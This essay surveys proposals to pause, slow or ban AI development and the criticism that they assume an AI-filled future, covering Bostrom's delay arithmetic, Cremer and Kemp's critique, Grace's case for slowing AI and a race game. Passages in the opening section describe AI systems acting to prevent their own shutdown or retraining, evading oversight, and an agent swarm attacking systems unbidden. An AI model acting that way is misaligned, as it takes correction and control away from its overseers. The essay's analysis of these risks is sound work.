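# Pausing or slowing AI development, and the criticism that it still assumes an AI-filled future

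## What a pause is, and what its critics say it takes for granted

A pause in AI development is a halt to the training of AI systems above some level of capability, until a set date or until some condition is met. Training is the stage at which a system acquires its abilities, using very large amounts of data and computation. The demand for a pause became widely known when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). In this open letter, the institute asked AI companies to stop such training for at least six months and wrote that "Humanity can enjoy a flourishing future with AI." Within days, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023), which studies the harms of AI systems already in use, replied that the race to build larger systems is "not a preordained path where our only choice is how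 fast to run".

Those two sentences contain most of the dispute. The Future of Life Institute wanted to reach a future with AI later and more safely. DAIR objected that a few companies had picked the direction, and that the people most affected by AI systems should have a say in it. Other critics have since sharpened the objection. They say the debate over a pause is about how fast to reach an AI-filled future, and leaves that future itself unexamined. They mean a society with advanced AI throughout its work, government, science and daily life.

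### The systems in question

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its makers, or humanity, intend.

Campaigners and politicians define AGI and superintelligence differently, which changes what their proposals would forbid. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute describes AGI as competitive with humanity's best at almost any task. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from the American legislators Sanders and Casar, sets a lower bar for superintelligence. It covers any system that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most people would call that AGI. On the day Senator Sanders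 announced the bill, OpenAI's president said that the company's new model, Astra, might qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill's ban on superintelligence could therefore apply to a model that has already been released.

The fear of losing control starts with how developers build AI systems. They train a large network, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and then test what it does, but a test can miss a goal that nobody intended. With a weak system, a person notices the mistake and corrects it. A system that plans far ahead might foresee the correction and act to prevent it, because it cannot reach its goal once it is switched off or retrained. The International AI Safety Report, as summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, ties loss of control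 to systems that can evade oversight and carry out long-term plans. If AI also does much of the work of building the next AI, people have less time to catch an error before it matters. People disagree about how likely this is, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats even a 10% chance of human extinction as reason enough to halt.

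In 2023, DAIR called the letter's "powerful digital minds" imaginary. Since then, a swarm of OpenAI's agents has attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cites the incident in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The attack was a real failure of control, but it is far from proof that a later system would kill everyone.

### From slowing down to refusing

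People use "pause" loosely for at least five different demands.

The mildest version is a slowdown, or pacing, in which development continues at a reduced rate, often with checks that a company must pass before each further step. Some company heads asked for this in 2026. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He hoped to gain a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. He still wants a future full of AI, which he believes could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The demand is vague, though. The industry critic Ed Zitron complained, in MyJoyOnline's *Questions mount over what an AI 'slowdown' would look like*, that nobody had given a substantive explanation of the word.

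The 2023 letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Other AI research and the use of products already on the market could continue. Companies were to spend the time agreeing on safety protocols with independent experts.

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) proposed a pause that would end when certain conditions are met rather than on a set date. It would stop the training of any general system that has more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, or looks likely to exceed GPT-4 in ability. An international agency would approve new training runs, and training could resume once developers can guarantee safety and there is strong democratic control. Narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, would be exempt. PauseAI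 adds that alignment may be unsolvable, and that if so, nobody should ever train such systems. In the February 2025 version of the proposal, the headline demand had become a "temporary pause" on the most powerful general systems, though the pause would still be permanent if alignment cannot be solved.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) largely leaves open what people would do during a very long halt, but it sketches a moratorium in which narrow AI for biology and medicine continues and more activities are permitted as understanding improves. Governments could lift the halt once humanity has justified confidence that further AI development will not cause a catastrophe.

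A conditional ban can be worded almost like a pause, but advocates of a pause expect it to end, while a conditional ban stays in force unless someone shows that its conditions have been met. The best-known example is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has 71,390 signatures. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. The second condition matters for the argument about destinations because the public could refuse a superintelligence that every scientist thought safe. The ban is compatible with a society full of AI, provided that none of it is superintelligent. In the accompanying announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute looks forward to a "pro-human AI renaissance"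 built on AI tools.

Unlike a pause, a permanent ban does not allow development to resume. Stop AI, a civil-resistance group, wants governments to ban AGI permanently because, it argues, no experiment could show that such a system will stay safe forever. It also wants them to destroy every existing general-purpose model at or above GPT-4's level and outlaw AI-generated text, images, audio and video. The group says it does not necessarily want to ban all AI, and it expects some room for specialised tools. But it proposes lowering the limit on training from 10^25 operations to 10^12. It compares the lower figure to the speed of IBM's Watson computer, although speed is measured in operations per second and the limit applies to total operations. A modern graphics card performs 10^12 operations in a fraction of a second, so the limit, taken literally, would rule out nearly every useful neural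 network.

A bill from Sanders and Casar combines two of these demands. It would ban superintelligence (permanently, according to Axios) and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running, with clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. Development of less capable AI could continue under the regulator's supervision.

Refusal means declining to build, buy or use AI systems in some part of life, regardless of how safe they are. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) distinguish an organisation's decision not to build a proposed system (non-development) from a decision to stop building or using one (abandonment). They found that the reasons are often not ethical, and include lack of money, poor data and falling customer interest. Dropping a system because it costs too much is not refusal as defined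 here. *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026) describes a clearer case, in which several job seekers chose not to use AI in their applications because they did not want employers to screen them with it. Their choice was not entirely free, though, because some of the tools had never been fully accessible to them.

A refusal lasts as long as the people concerned keep to it. Neither progress on alignment nor proof of safety would give them a reason to end it, which is why refusal comes last in the order. It can still be far narrower in scope than Stop AI's programme, because one workplace or profession can refuse AI while the rest of society adopts it widely.

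### Three claims in one criticism

The criticism that pause advocates assume an AI-filled future combines three distinct claims, and there are hints of all three in DAIR's short reply. They should be considered separately, because a reader can accept one and reject the others.

The claim about motives is that pause advocates themselves want an AI utopia. DAIR described the Future of Life Institute as generally aligned with a vision in which people become enhanced posthumans, colonise space and create trillions of digital people. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) gathered the views of 37 people, most of them early signatories of the letter, and included interviews with 21. Every respondent was hopeful about some part of AI, but they hoped for things like drug discovery, fusion energy and wider access to education. Almost none had much hope, when they signed, that a six-month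 pause would actually happen. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed although he "disagreed with almost every line".

A signature on the letter is weak evidence of the signer's vision of the future. The sample was small and self-selected, and it doesn't show what the institute's staff, who drafted the letter, wanted. Some people close to the AI safety movement also question whether an AI-filled future is desirable. *What if we just didn't build AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, looks for flaws in several utopian blueprints.

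The claim about logic is that the argument for a pause works only if an AI-filled future is worth reaching. This could be true even if no advocate cared about utopia, so testing it requires analyzing the argument's premises, not interviewing advocates. The simplest version of the argument, which has few premises, is that a system might kill everyone, so nobody should build it before knowing that it will not. *What happens after we stop AI* compares this to a burning house, whose owner puts out the fire before deciding whether to go on living there.

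Another version of the case for a pause does depend on a grand future. The "astronomical waste" argument holds that future civilisations could contain so much value that making sure they arise matters far more than whether they arise slightly sooner or later. *The standard case for delaying AI* objects that AI systems that displaced humanity might build a vast civilisation of their own, so losing humanity would not necessarily mean losing all future value. Anyone who still favours delay must then care about something more particular, such as the people alive now or the survival of human beings as such. If so, the case for stopping need not assume a grand future, but the case for resuming is harder to make without saying what future AI should lead to. To prefer a pause to a permanent ban, one has to think safe AI of this kind might be worth having, or at least that people later should be free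 to decide that it is.

Taking a future for granted can mean wanting it or merely expecting it. Fisher (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argues that the question of whether AGI will transform society comes before the question of whether the change will help or harm. The Future of Life Institute said in its answers to questions about the letter that it assumes AGI is possible and nearer than many expected. Someone can hold that view and dread the outcome, so critics who treat the expectation as a wish have not yet shown anything about motives.

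The claim about effect is that pause campaigns, whatever their motives, narrow public debate to the question of speed. DAIR made a version of this claim when it said that the letter's language steers discussion towards hypothetical risks and away from exploited workers and concentrated power. The institute answered that present and future harms are not mutually exclusive challenges, and listed its support for measures such as the EU's AI Act. That is evidence of what the institute intended and did, but the letter's effect on debate may have been different. Researchers could help test the claim by showing some people warnings about extinction and others something else, then measuring whether concern about jobs or discrimination falls. They could also check whether the laws that follow a campaign deal only with the most powerful models or also with the ordinary uses of AI that people may want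 to refuse.

Some opponents of a pause make none of these claims, because they want the AI-filled future that pause advocates are supposedly heading towards, and they object to the delay. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* likens pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880. It argues that AI able to replace human labour could multiply economic growth tenfold or more, so stopping it would eventually mean stopping nearly all growth.

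## Why early writers on existential risk wanted advanced technology but would accept delay (2002–2021)

Like those opponents of a pause, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wanted what advanced technology could bring. In the early 2000s he estimated how much would be lost with each second of delay. He found the loss enormous, but still concluded that people should accept almost any delay that made the outcome safer. His papers helped found the academic study of human extinction, and they are also a good test of the claim that a pause logically requires a future worth reaching.

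### A plateau counted as a catastrophe

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Under the second half of that definition, a catastrophe could be existential without killing anyone, if humanity permanently lost the chance to become much more than it is now.

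He sorted these risks into four classes. A bang is sudden extinction, for instance through nuclear war or a hostile AI. In a crunch, humanity survives but can never enhance itself further. The Alignment Forum's entry *Existential risk* lists exhausted resources and social or governmental pressure that ends technological development among the possible causes. In a shriek, the advanced technology arrives but serves a bad purpose. Moore (2016), writing for general readers, gives the example of a few people who use the first superintelligent computer to rule the world forever. A whimper is the mildest class, which Moore describes as a collision with long-term limits on expansion, or on what it means to be human.

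In 2013 Bostrom reorganised his list of existential risks around "technological maturity", the level of technology that gives the highest feasible economic productivity and control over nature. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), a critique of the field, summarises the new list: humanity might die out before reaching maturity, never reach it because civilisation collapses or levels off, reach it in an irredeemably flawed form, or reach it and then ruin itself. The list therefore includes a permanent plateau as well as extinction. Bostrom added that permanently preventing any transformation of human biology might be an existential catastrophe. This reflects transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to move beyond their present biological limits.

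The claim about motives is true of Bostrom, but his definition of existential risk covers only permanent losses. A pause that ends, even after a thousand years, leaves humanity's potential unchanged. A permanent ban on AGI, like the one Stop AI wants, comes close to his description of a crunch.

### What a second of delay costs

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost when space settlement is delayed. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to hold about 10^13 stars. He estimated that a star surrounded by very advanced computers might power 10^42 operations a second, and that a human brain performs 10^17 or fewer. The supercluster could then support roughly 10^38 simulated human lives per century, so each second's delay in settling it forgoes about 10^29 lives. For readers who doubt that a simulation could be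 a person, he repeated the calculation with ten billion biological humans around each star and still found a loss of more than ten trillion lives a second.

Bostrom argued that a utilitarian, who judges actions by the total well-being they produce, should put reducing existential risk ahead of settling space quickly, despite the apparent case for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people today could shift the date of settlement by years or decades at most, whereas extinction would lose everything. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years.

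The argument does not depend on a narrow idea of happiness, since Bostrom allowed that friendship, character or beauty might be part of what makes a life go well. It does assume that welfare can be added up across people and that distant lives have much the same weight as present ones. In this paper, safety means the probability that humanity will eventually colonise the universe, so the purpose of delay is to make that future more likely, much as the critics say.

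### Changing the order of inventions

Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means speeding up some technologies and slowing others so that they arrive in the safest order. Researchers would try to have a defence ready before the weapon it defends against, or a method of aligning powerful AI before the AI itself. He did not conclude that anyone should stop technology.

The proposal rested on Bostrom's view that if technological development does not stop altogether, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability. He later called this the Technological Completion Conjecture. If it is true, a country's refusal to build something mainly affects who builds it first and what else exists by then. Slowing a dangerous technology can still be worthwhile because it gives people time to develop protective ones, so the proposal is compatible with a temporary pause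 on frontier AI but not with a permanent ban.

Bostrom's definition of existential risk also ruled out a general halt to technological development. In 2002 he wrote, "Without technology, our chances of avoiding existential risk would therefore be nil." His reason was that failing to develop a technological civilisation was, by definition, an existential disaster. This conclusion follows from how he used the term and is not evidence about whether people could live well for a very long time with less technology.

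### When a delay pays

A short calculation shows how much work the hoped-for future does in all this. Suppose that a good future would last T years if it began today, and that it must end on a fixed date, when the usable energy runs out. A delay of d years then takes away the fraction d/T of it. Suppose also that building the technology carries some risk of losing everything, and that the delay lowers this risk. The delay pays when

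(1 − risk after delay) × (1 − d/T) > 1 − risk now

If T is one billion years and the risk falls from 10% to 9%, the condition becomes 0.91 × (1 − d/T) > 0.90, which holds for any delay d shorter than about 11 million years. This is Bostrom's result from 2003. A six-month pause, like the one the Future of Life Institute asked for, would be worth it if it lowered the risk by one chance in two billion.

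The result changes for someone who cares only about people alive now and thinks safe AI would let them live for many centuries. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Everyone who dies during the delay misses the good future entirely. In the formula, the share of people still alive after d years replaces (1 − d/T). The table shows how far the risk would have to fall from 10% to justify each delay, if the death rate stays at 0.75%.

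| Length of delay | Good future of one billion years | Only people now alive |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | less than a ten-millionth of a percentage point | 0.34 percentage points |
| One year | less than a ten-millionth of a percentage point | 0.68 percentage points |
| Ten years | less than a millionth of a percentage point | 7 percentage points |
| Twenty years | about two millionths of a percentage point | no fall is large enough |

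In the last column, waiting stops being worthwhile after about 14 years even if it would make AI perfectly safe, because by then a tenth of the people have died. Bostrom had already written in 2003 that a utilitarian concerned only with existing people would have to weigh the risk of their dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe for the whole species, and should put more emphasis on speed. The hope of utopia can therefore support either a pause of millions of years or rapid development, depending on who is meant to benefit from it.

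For someone who expects life with safe AI to be about as long and as good as life without it, a delay takes nothing away, because the people who die while waiting would have died anyway. Any reduction in risk is therefore worth the wait. Even a pause in which nobody learns anything about safety is a small gain, because people get to live those years before facing the risk.

The claim about logic is therefore wrong about starting a pause, but it has some merit about ending one. Let k be the value of a future with safe AI divided by the value of a future without it. Resuming makes sense when (1 − risk) × k is greater than 1. If k is 1, no risk above zero is acceptable and the pause goes on forever. If safe AI would make the future 5% better, resuming makes sense at a risk of up to about 4.8%. A few good medicines might provide that 5%, which is far short of utopia. A rival about to build the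 system anyway would also raise k, because holding back would lead to a worse future.

Bostrom's case for accepting a delay of millions of years holds only if civilisation is otherwise safe, because something else might destroy it in the meantime. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) gives a formula for this trade-off. Roughly, humanity should wait for as long as another year of safety work improves its chances by more than a year of other dangers reduces them. If, for illustration, those other dangers came to 0.1% a year, a ten-year wait would reduce the expected future by about 1%, a million times the share lost by taking ten years from a billion. Binder was surprised at how easily an AI risk of a few per cent could become a rational gamble for humanity, and noted that selfish actors should be willing to take even greater risks.

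### Bostrom's case for haste

More than twenty years after *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2026) examined in detail the case of people now alive, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation that a patient with severe heart disease is deciding whether to have. He prefers this to the comparison with Russian roulette that pause advocates often make, because the patient will die without the operation.

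His simplest model assumes the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence works, it cuts everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching immediately then raises life expectancy as long as the risk of failure is below 97%. This is the inequality above with k = 1,400/40 = 35. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%. Both figures are break-even points for life expectancy, and Bostrom does not recommend running a 97% risk.

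He then lets people wait while safety research brings the risk down. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best waiting time for many combinations of starting risk and rate of safety progress. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years when the risk falls by a tenth each year and 3.9 years when it halves each year. When progress is very slow, launching early is also best in most cases, because waiting reduces the risk so little. But if the risk is 99% and never falls, nobody should launch.

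Some of these answers depend heavily on the assumptions. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, launching at once is best in the basic model. If people value the future 3% less for each year they have to wait, the best delay becomes 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life today, launching at once is best again.

Bostrom also assumes that 2.5% of people die each year from the start, which gives an average of 40 remaining years. The actual figure is about 0.75%, because most people alive are fairly young. Using 1% in his formula, to allow for an ageing population, raises the best wait in the first example from eight months to more than eight and a half years. So even on Bostrom's own premises, the case for a delay of several years is stronger than his main figures suggest.

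A more elaborate model separates the years before AGI exists from the period between building it and releasing it widely. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at the start of the second period, when researchers can study the real system and use its abilities to speed up their work. Under many assumptions, the best plan is to move quickly towards AGI and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". PauseAI wants nearly the reverse, a halt before anyone builds AGI. The windfall also depends on researchers keeping a finished AGI under control while they experiment on it, which pause advocates doubt they could do.

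The best launch date differs from person to person. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. Giving extra weight to the worst off therefore shortens the best delay further.

Bostrom also lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong. It might come too early and use up the public's patience. Secret or military programmes might carry on. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that progress is explosive when it ends. The last item is a brief moratorium that becomes a "permaban". He thinks this less likely if officials impose the moratorium on technical grounds than if it grows out of a political movement that "stigmatizes the very idea of superintelligence". Critics who want the public to question an AI-filled future are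 asking for something very like the movement that Bostrom counts as a hazard.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads *Optimal timing for superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. A critic on the forum LessWrong predicted that people would quote the paper's surgery metaphor as support for going faster and forget the assumptions behind it. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse concern for existing people alone as the correct view, all things considered, but that it might be one consideration among several in a more complex ethics. The paper says that it does not, by itself, support any particular policy. Bostrom had planned a companion analysis that would count future generations, but he set it aside and says he may never finish it. If it followed his 2003 paper, it would presumably favour much more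 patience.

### Democratising Risk

Cremer and Kemp's critique came from inside the field. Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which Bostrom directed, and Kemp worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They called the field's dominant school the techno-utopian approach and said it rests on three pillars.

Transhumanism offers the hope of better, posthuman lives. Total utilitarianism holds that people should maximise the total amount of well-being, so creating a new happy person counts in the same way as benefiting an existing one. Strong longtermism adds that, in at least some situations, people ought to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the distant future. Together, these three views lead from the claim that a fully developed technological future could contain enormous value to an overwhelming duty to bring it about. Cremer and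 Kemp described the approach as an ideal type, which individual writers fit to varying degrees, but they found it in nearly every well-known book on the subject. Gebru and Torres later grouped transhumanism and longtermism with five other ideologies under the acronym TESCREAL.

Cremer and Kemp argued that most people do not share these beliefs. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, so total utilitarians must be a smaller group. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men, with a median age in the early thirties. Neither survey measures public opinion. Cremer and Kemp conceded that nobody knew how many people would accept transhumanist ideas if asked, and that an unpopular view can still be correct. They objected that a small group, with rich donors and offices in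 Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, was deciding for everyone which risks were worth taking.

Cremer and Kemp give an example that is hard to answer. If humanity lived on Earth, sustainably and fairly, for the next billion years without major technological progress, Bostrom's definition would class that as an existential catastrophe, along with a nuclear war that killed everyone next week. Bostrom's arithmetic also makes the two outcomes nearly equally bad, which being in the same class would not do by itself. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate of 10^16 future people if humanity stays on Earth, which is almost nothing compared with 10^38 lives per century.

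In a revised version of *Democratising Risk*, published as a book chapter, Cremer and Kemp (2024) say that the field's main texts treat stopping technology as "deeply difficult, undesirable, or outright impossible". Some authors rely on Bostrom's conjecture that every capability will eventually be developed. Others argue that military and economic competition will force states to build anything that gives them a large advantage, or that campaigns against a technology are a poor use of effort. All of them set a ban aside. Cremer and Kemp argue that nobody had properly explained why speeding up and slowing down dozens of interlinked technologies in the right order should be easier than prohibiting the dangerous ones.

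They offer weather modification as a counterexample. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supply lines, and a 1976 convention against hostile uses of such techniques seems to have curtailed further research. The case shows that states can agree to give up a military technology, but it is a weaker precedent for AI, which has enormous commercial value.

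Cremer and Kemp suspected that some authors did not want to stop, whether or not they thought it was feasible. Bostrom and a co-author had called halting technological development "hardly realistic" and so harmful that it would itself be a catastrophe. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, author of *The Precipice* (2020), ranked AI as the largest existential risk of the coming century, yet he recommended research on aligned AGI over delaying or stopping AI. Cremer and Kemp noticed that researchers in the same field were often willing to stop dangerous research in biology. They suggested that these researchers might want AI more, because AI, unlike experiments that make viruses more dangerous, is central to the techno-utopian future. The inference is plausible but far from certain, because biology also has narrower experiments to ban and fewer companies racing to do them.

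Ord also wrote that a complete end to technological progress would "ensure our destruction at the hands of natural risks" such as asteroids. Cremer and Kemp replied that people could defend themselves with existing technology, or develop the few protective technologies they need without developing others. They also cited an estimate that natural hazards have at most about a 0.05% chance of causing human extinction per century. At that rate, humanity would last around 200,000 years on average, so Ord's argument does not apply to a pause of decades or centuries.

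Ord did leave room for people to question which future to aim for. He wanted humanity to reduce existential risk to a low level first, and then to hold a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of humanity's potential. Cremer and Kemp thought this order was wrong, because until people decide what they value, they cannot say which futures besides extinction count as disasters, and so cannot tell when they have reached safety. They proposed separating the study of what might kill everyone from the ethics of what humanity should become, and leaving decisions about risk to citizens' assemblies and other democratic bodies. Someone who followed this advice could support a pause to prevent extinction without agreeing with others about what should come afterwards.

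### The replies on the Effective Altruism Forum

Cremer announced the 2021 paper in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021), a post on the forum of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. She wrote that senior scholars had tried to prevent publication, largely for fear of offending donors. Several people who controlled such funding replied that they welcomed the criticism and would not hold it against anyone. Their replies show that prominent funders were willing to defend the paper's publication in public, but do not settle whether the fear had been reasonable.

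One commenter called the paper poorly argued because it took on too much at once and often asserted its case against the techno-utopian approach without arguing for it. The commenter found it hard to believe that none of the paper's twenty or more reviewers had defended differential technological development. The commenter also objected that the paper didn't address how a democracy could represent people who are not yet born. Both complaints have some merit. Citizens' assemblies represent only living people, who might reasonably choose the haste of Bostrom's 2026 paper at the expense of later generations.

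The most pointed objection was to Cremer and Kemp's claim that it is unclear why a long future without industry would be abhorrent to people who value virtue, freedom or equality. One commenter answered that such a future would mean a child and infant mortality rate of 48.6%, which was abhorrent enough. Another replied that the paper was about stopping particular technologies, such as AGI, and that many jurisdictions had banned government use of facial recognition without turning against technology in general. The first commenter was not persuaded, and said that anyone who can accept the loss of industry has very little technology left to defend beyond things like better fishhooks.

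The mortality figure is a good reason not to give up industry, and Cremer and Kemp pass over it too lightly in their sentence. It is a much weaker reason to build superintelligence. Child deaths before modern medicine are a matter of record, but the lives that would be lost by banning superintelligence are a forecast, and forecasts of its benefits range from a handful of new drugs to Bostrom's 1,400 years.

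## The case for slowing AI reaches the AI safety community (2022)

Bostrom's 2003 arithmetic implies that a utilitarian should accept almost any delay that makes AI safer. But for most of the next two decades, people who feared AI did little to delay it. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) asked why. Grace runs AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, and she published the essay three months before the Future of Life Institute's open letter. She could speak only for her own part of a large community, where people seemed glad to avoid speeding AI up but unwilling even to discuss slowing it down.

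### Why people who feared AI did not try to slow it

Their original plan was to build a safe superintelligence before anyone built a dangerous one. Grace makes fun of this in an imaginary conversation in which the worried people try to design "a godlike super-AI of perfect goodness" and give up after a decade and a half. Someone then suggests stopping the dangerous AI instead. They reply that this would mean coordinating a lot of people, and that they aren't delusional. Grace did not think slowing AI would be easy, but she objected to the double standard of making huge efforts to solve huge technical difficulties while treating political difficulties as a reason to end the discussion.

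Many of these people also had friends at the AI companies. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), an audio version of Scott Alexander's blog, compared this to oil companies and environmental activists going to the same parties. Two of the biggest AI safety teams worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, then the two biggest developers of advanced AI. Some people saw a campaign for slower progress as "defecting" against friends. Grace replied that AI researchers presumably do not want to destroy the world, and have no right to endanger it. She added that if safety advocates feared the companies would punish them, they should say so and stop calling caution a betrayal.

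Others thought a slowdown was impossible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about AI, argued in a passage Grace quotes that graphics chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. He wrote that two years after the leading developer gained the ability to destroy the world, five others would have it too. The researcher Steven Byrnes expected regulation to fail because everyone likes research that creates jobs and cures diseases. He also thought the attempt would make AI researchers see safety advocates as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites".

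People feared looking like Luddites partly because they were grateful for modern technology and found it painful to seem to oppose it. Some also had a personal reason to hurry. If AI arrived later, posterity would be fine, but their own generation might die "on the cusp of a utopian eternity". This matters for the claim about motives, because Grace counted the hope for an AI utopia among the reasons people around her had *not* asked for a slowdown. Her evidence is conversations with friends and colleagues, not a survey.

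### Dull ways to slow a technology

Grace used "slowing" to cover most of the range from pacing to a conditional ban. It could mean a general slowdown, for example because funding falls, or a shift of effort from riskier to safer work, which resembles Bostrom's differential technological development. It could also mean halting a whole category of systems until people are confident that it is safe. She added that the halt might be permanent for systems that turned out to be intrinsically unsafe.

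She suspected that the phrase "slow down AI" made people think of terrorism or an implausible global agreement. Most of the actions she listed are more ordinary. Researchers can decline to work on dangerous systems and persuade colleagues to do the same. Campaigners can negotiate with developers, pay them to stop or criticise them in public. Investors can move their money, governments can restrict the supply of chips, and companies can publish less. Journals could certify a scientist's discovery without printing the details, much as the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues kept nuclear research from helping Germany in the 1940s.

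Grace argues that slowing AI doesn't require everyone to sign a treaty. She points out that the whole world eats very little sand, because hardly anybody gains by eating it. People also avoid wearing Victorian clothes in the street, even if they find them beautiful, because it would be odd. If AI is likely to kill its makers, accurate information about that danger might slow development considerably, and social disapproval or similar laws in different countries could slow it further.

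One reader objected that sand offers nothing, whereas an AI model slightly better than the last one usually helps people and kills nobody. Developers could therefore keep taking small, profitable steps without knowing which one will be fatal. The objection is a good one, because Grace's comparison works for a developer who believes the next system will probably be fatal, and few developers believe that.

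### Technologies that people held back

To show that restraint is ordinary, Grace listed valuable technologies that she estimated people had developed or adopted far more slowly than they could have because of worries about safety or ethics. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year. Biologists halted some early experiments with recombinant DNA and then agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference. Scientists in many countries have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of babies, though their countries have no explicit agreement against it. When a scientist in China edited the genes of babies, the authorities imprisoned him. Grace also listed nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food and geoengineering.

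Penicillin was slow to be developed even though nobody was trying to hold it back. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial diseases were killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time. Grace concluded that economic forces drive technology less strongly than people assume.

These cases are good evidence that people don't inevitably build whatever they can. They are weaker evidence that restraint is wise, and the vaccine ban probably caused many deaths. Nuclear technology is an awkward precedent, because countries held back from building reactors while they built thousands of warheads. If AI followed the same course, the public would lose useful products while armies kept the dangerous systems.

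As a counterexample, sceptics of the essay cited research that makes viruses more dangerous, which governments were still funding after the covid pandemic even though it has few powerful defenders. Others answered that the United States had already taken a much costlier step over AI by restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Those restrictions show that a government can interfere with AI on a large scale, though the American aim was to stay ahead of a rival.

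### A race that neither side has to run

People who think AI cannot be slowed usually argue that countries and companies are in an arms race. An ordinary arms race is what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by building weapons whatever the other does, so both build them and end up worse off than if neither had. Grace argued that AI may be a different game if building it can kill everyone, including the builder.

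In her example, each of two players either builds advanced AI or holds back. A player who builds loses one unit. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe in which each player loses ten units. If there is no catastrophe and only one player has built, that player takes ten units from the other. A lone builder therefore expects −1 + ½ × 10 − ½ × 10 = −1, and the player who held back loses ten with or without a catastrophe. If both build, neither takes anything from the other, and each expects −1 − ½ × 10 = −6. In the table, your payoff comes first.

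| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **You build** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

Each side's best choice is to do whatever the other does. If both hold back, neither gains by changing course alone, and the same is true if both build. Two sides that trust each other can therefore stay out of the race without outside enforcement.

The result depends on the 50% chance of catastrophe. If that chance is p instead, building against a rival who holds back yields 9 − 20p, which is positive when p is below 45%. Against a rival who builds, building is better when p is below 90%. So below 45% the game is an ordinary arms race, and above 90% nobody should build. Grace reports that the median AI researcher in surveys put the chance of human extinction at 5–10%, which would make the game an arms race under these payoffs.

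But the game also treats losing to a rival and extinction as equally bad, at minus ten units each. If extinction is minus 100 units instead, the lower threshold falls from 45% to about 8%, and the upper one doesn't change. Grace said she had made up all the numbers, and that her point was only that nobody should assume an arms race.

In this game, the only gain from building AI is what the winner takes from the loser. If safe AI also benefited each player directly, then at a 50% risk, a benefit of more than 12 units would make both players prefer building together to holding back together. The hope of a wonderful AI future therefore weakens this argument for restraint, which is strongest for someone who expects nothing good from AI.

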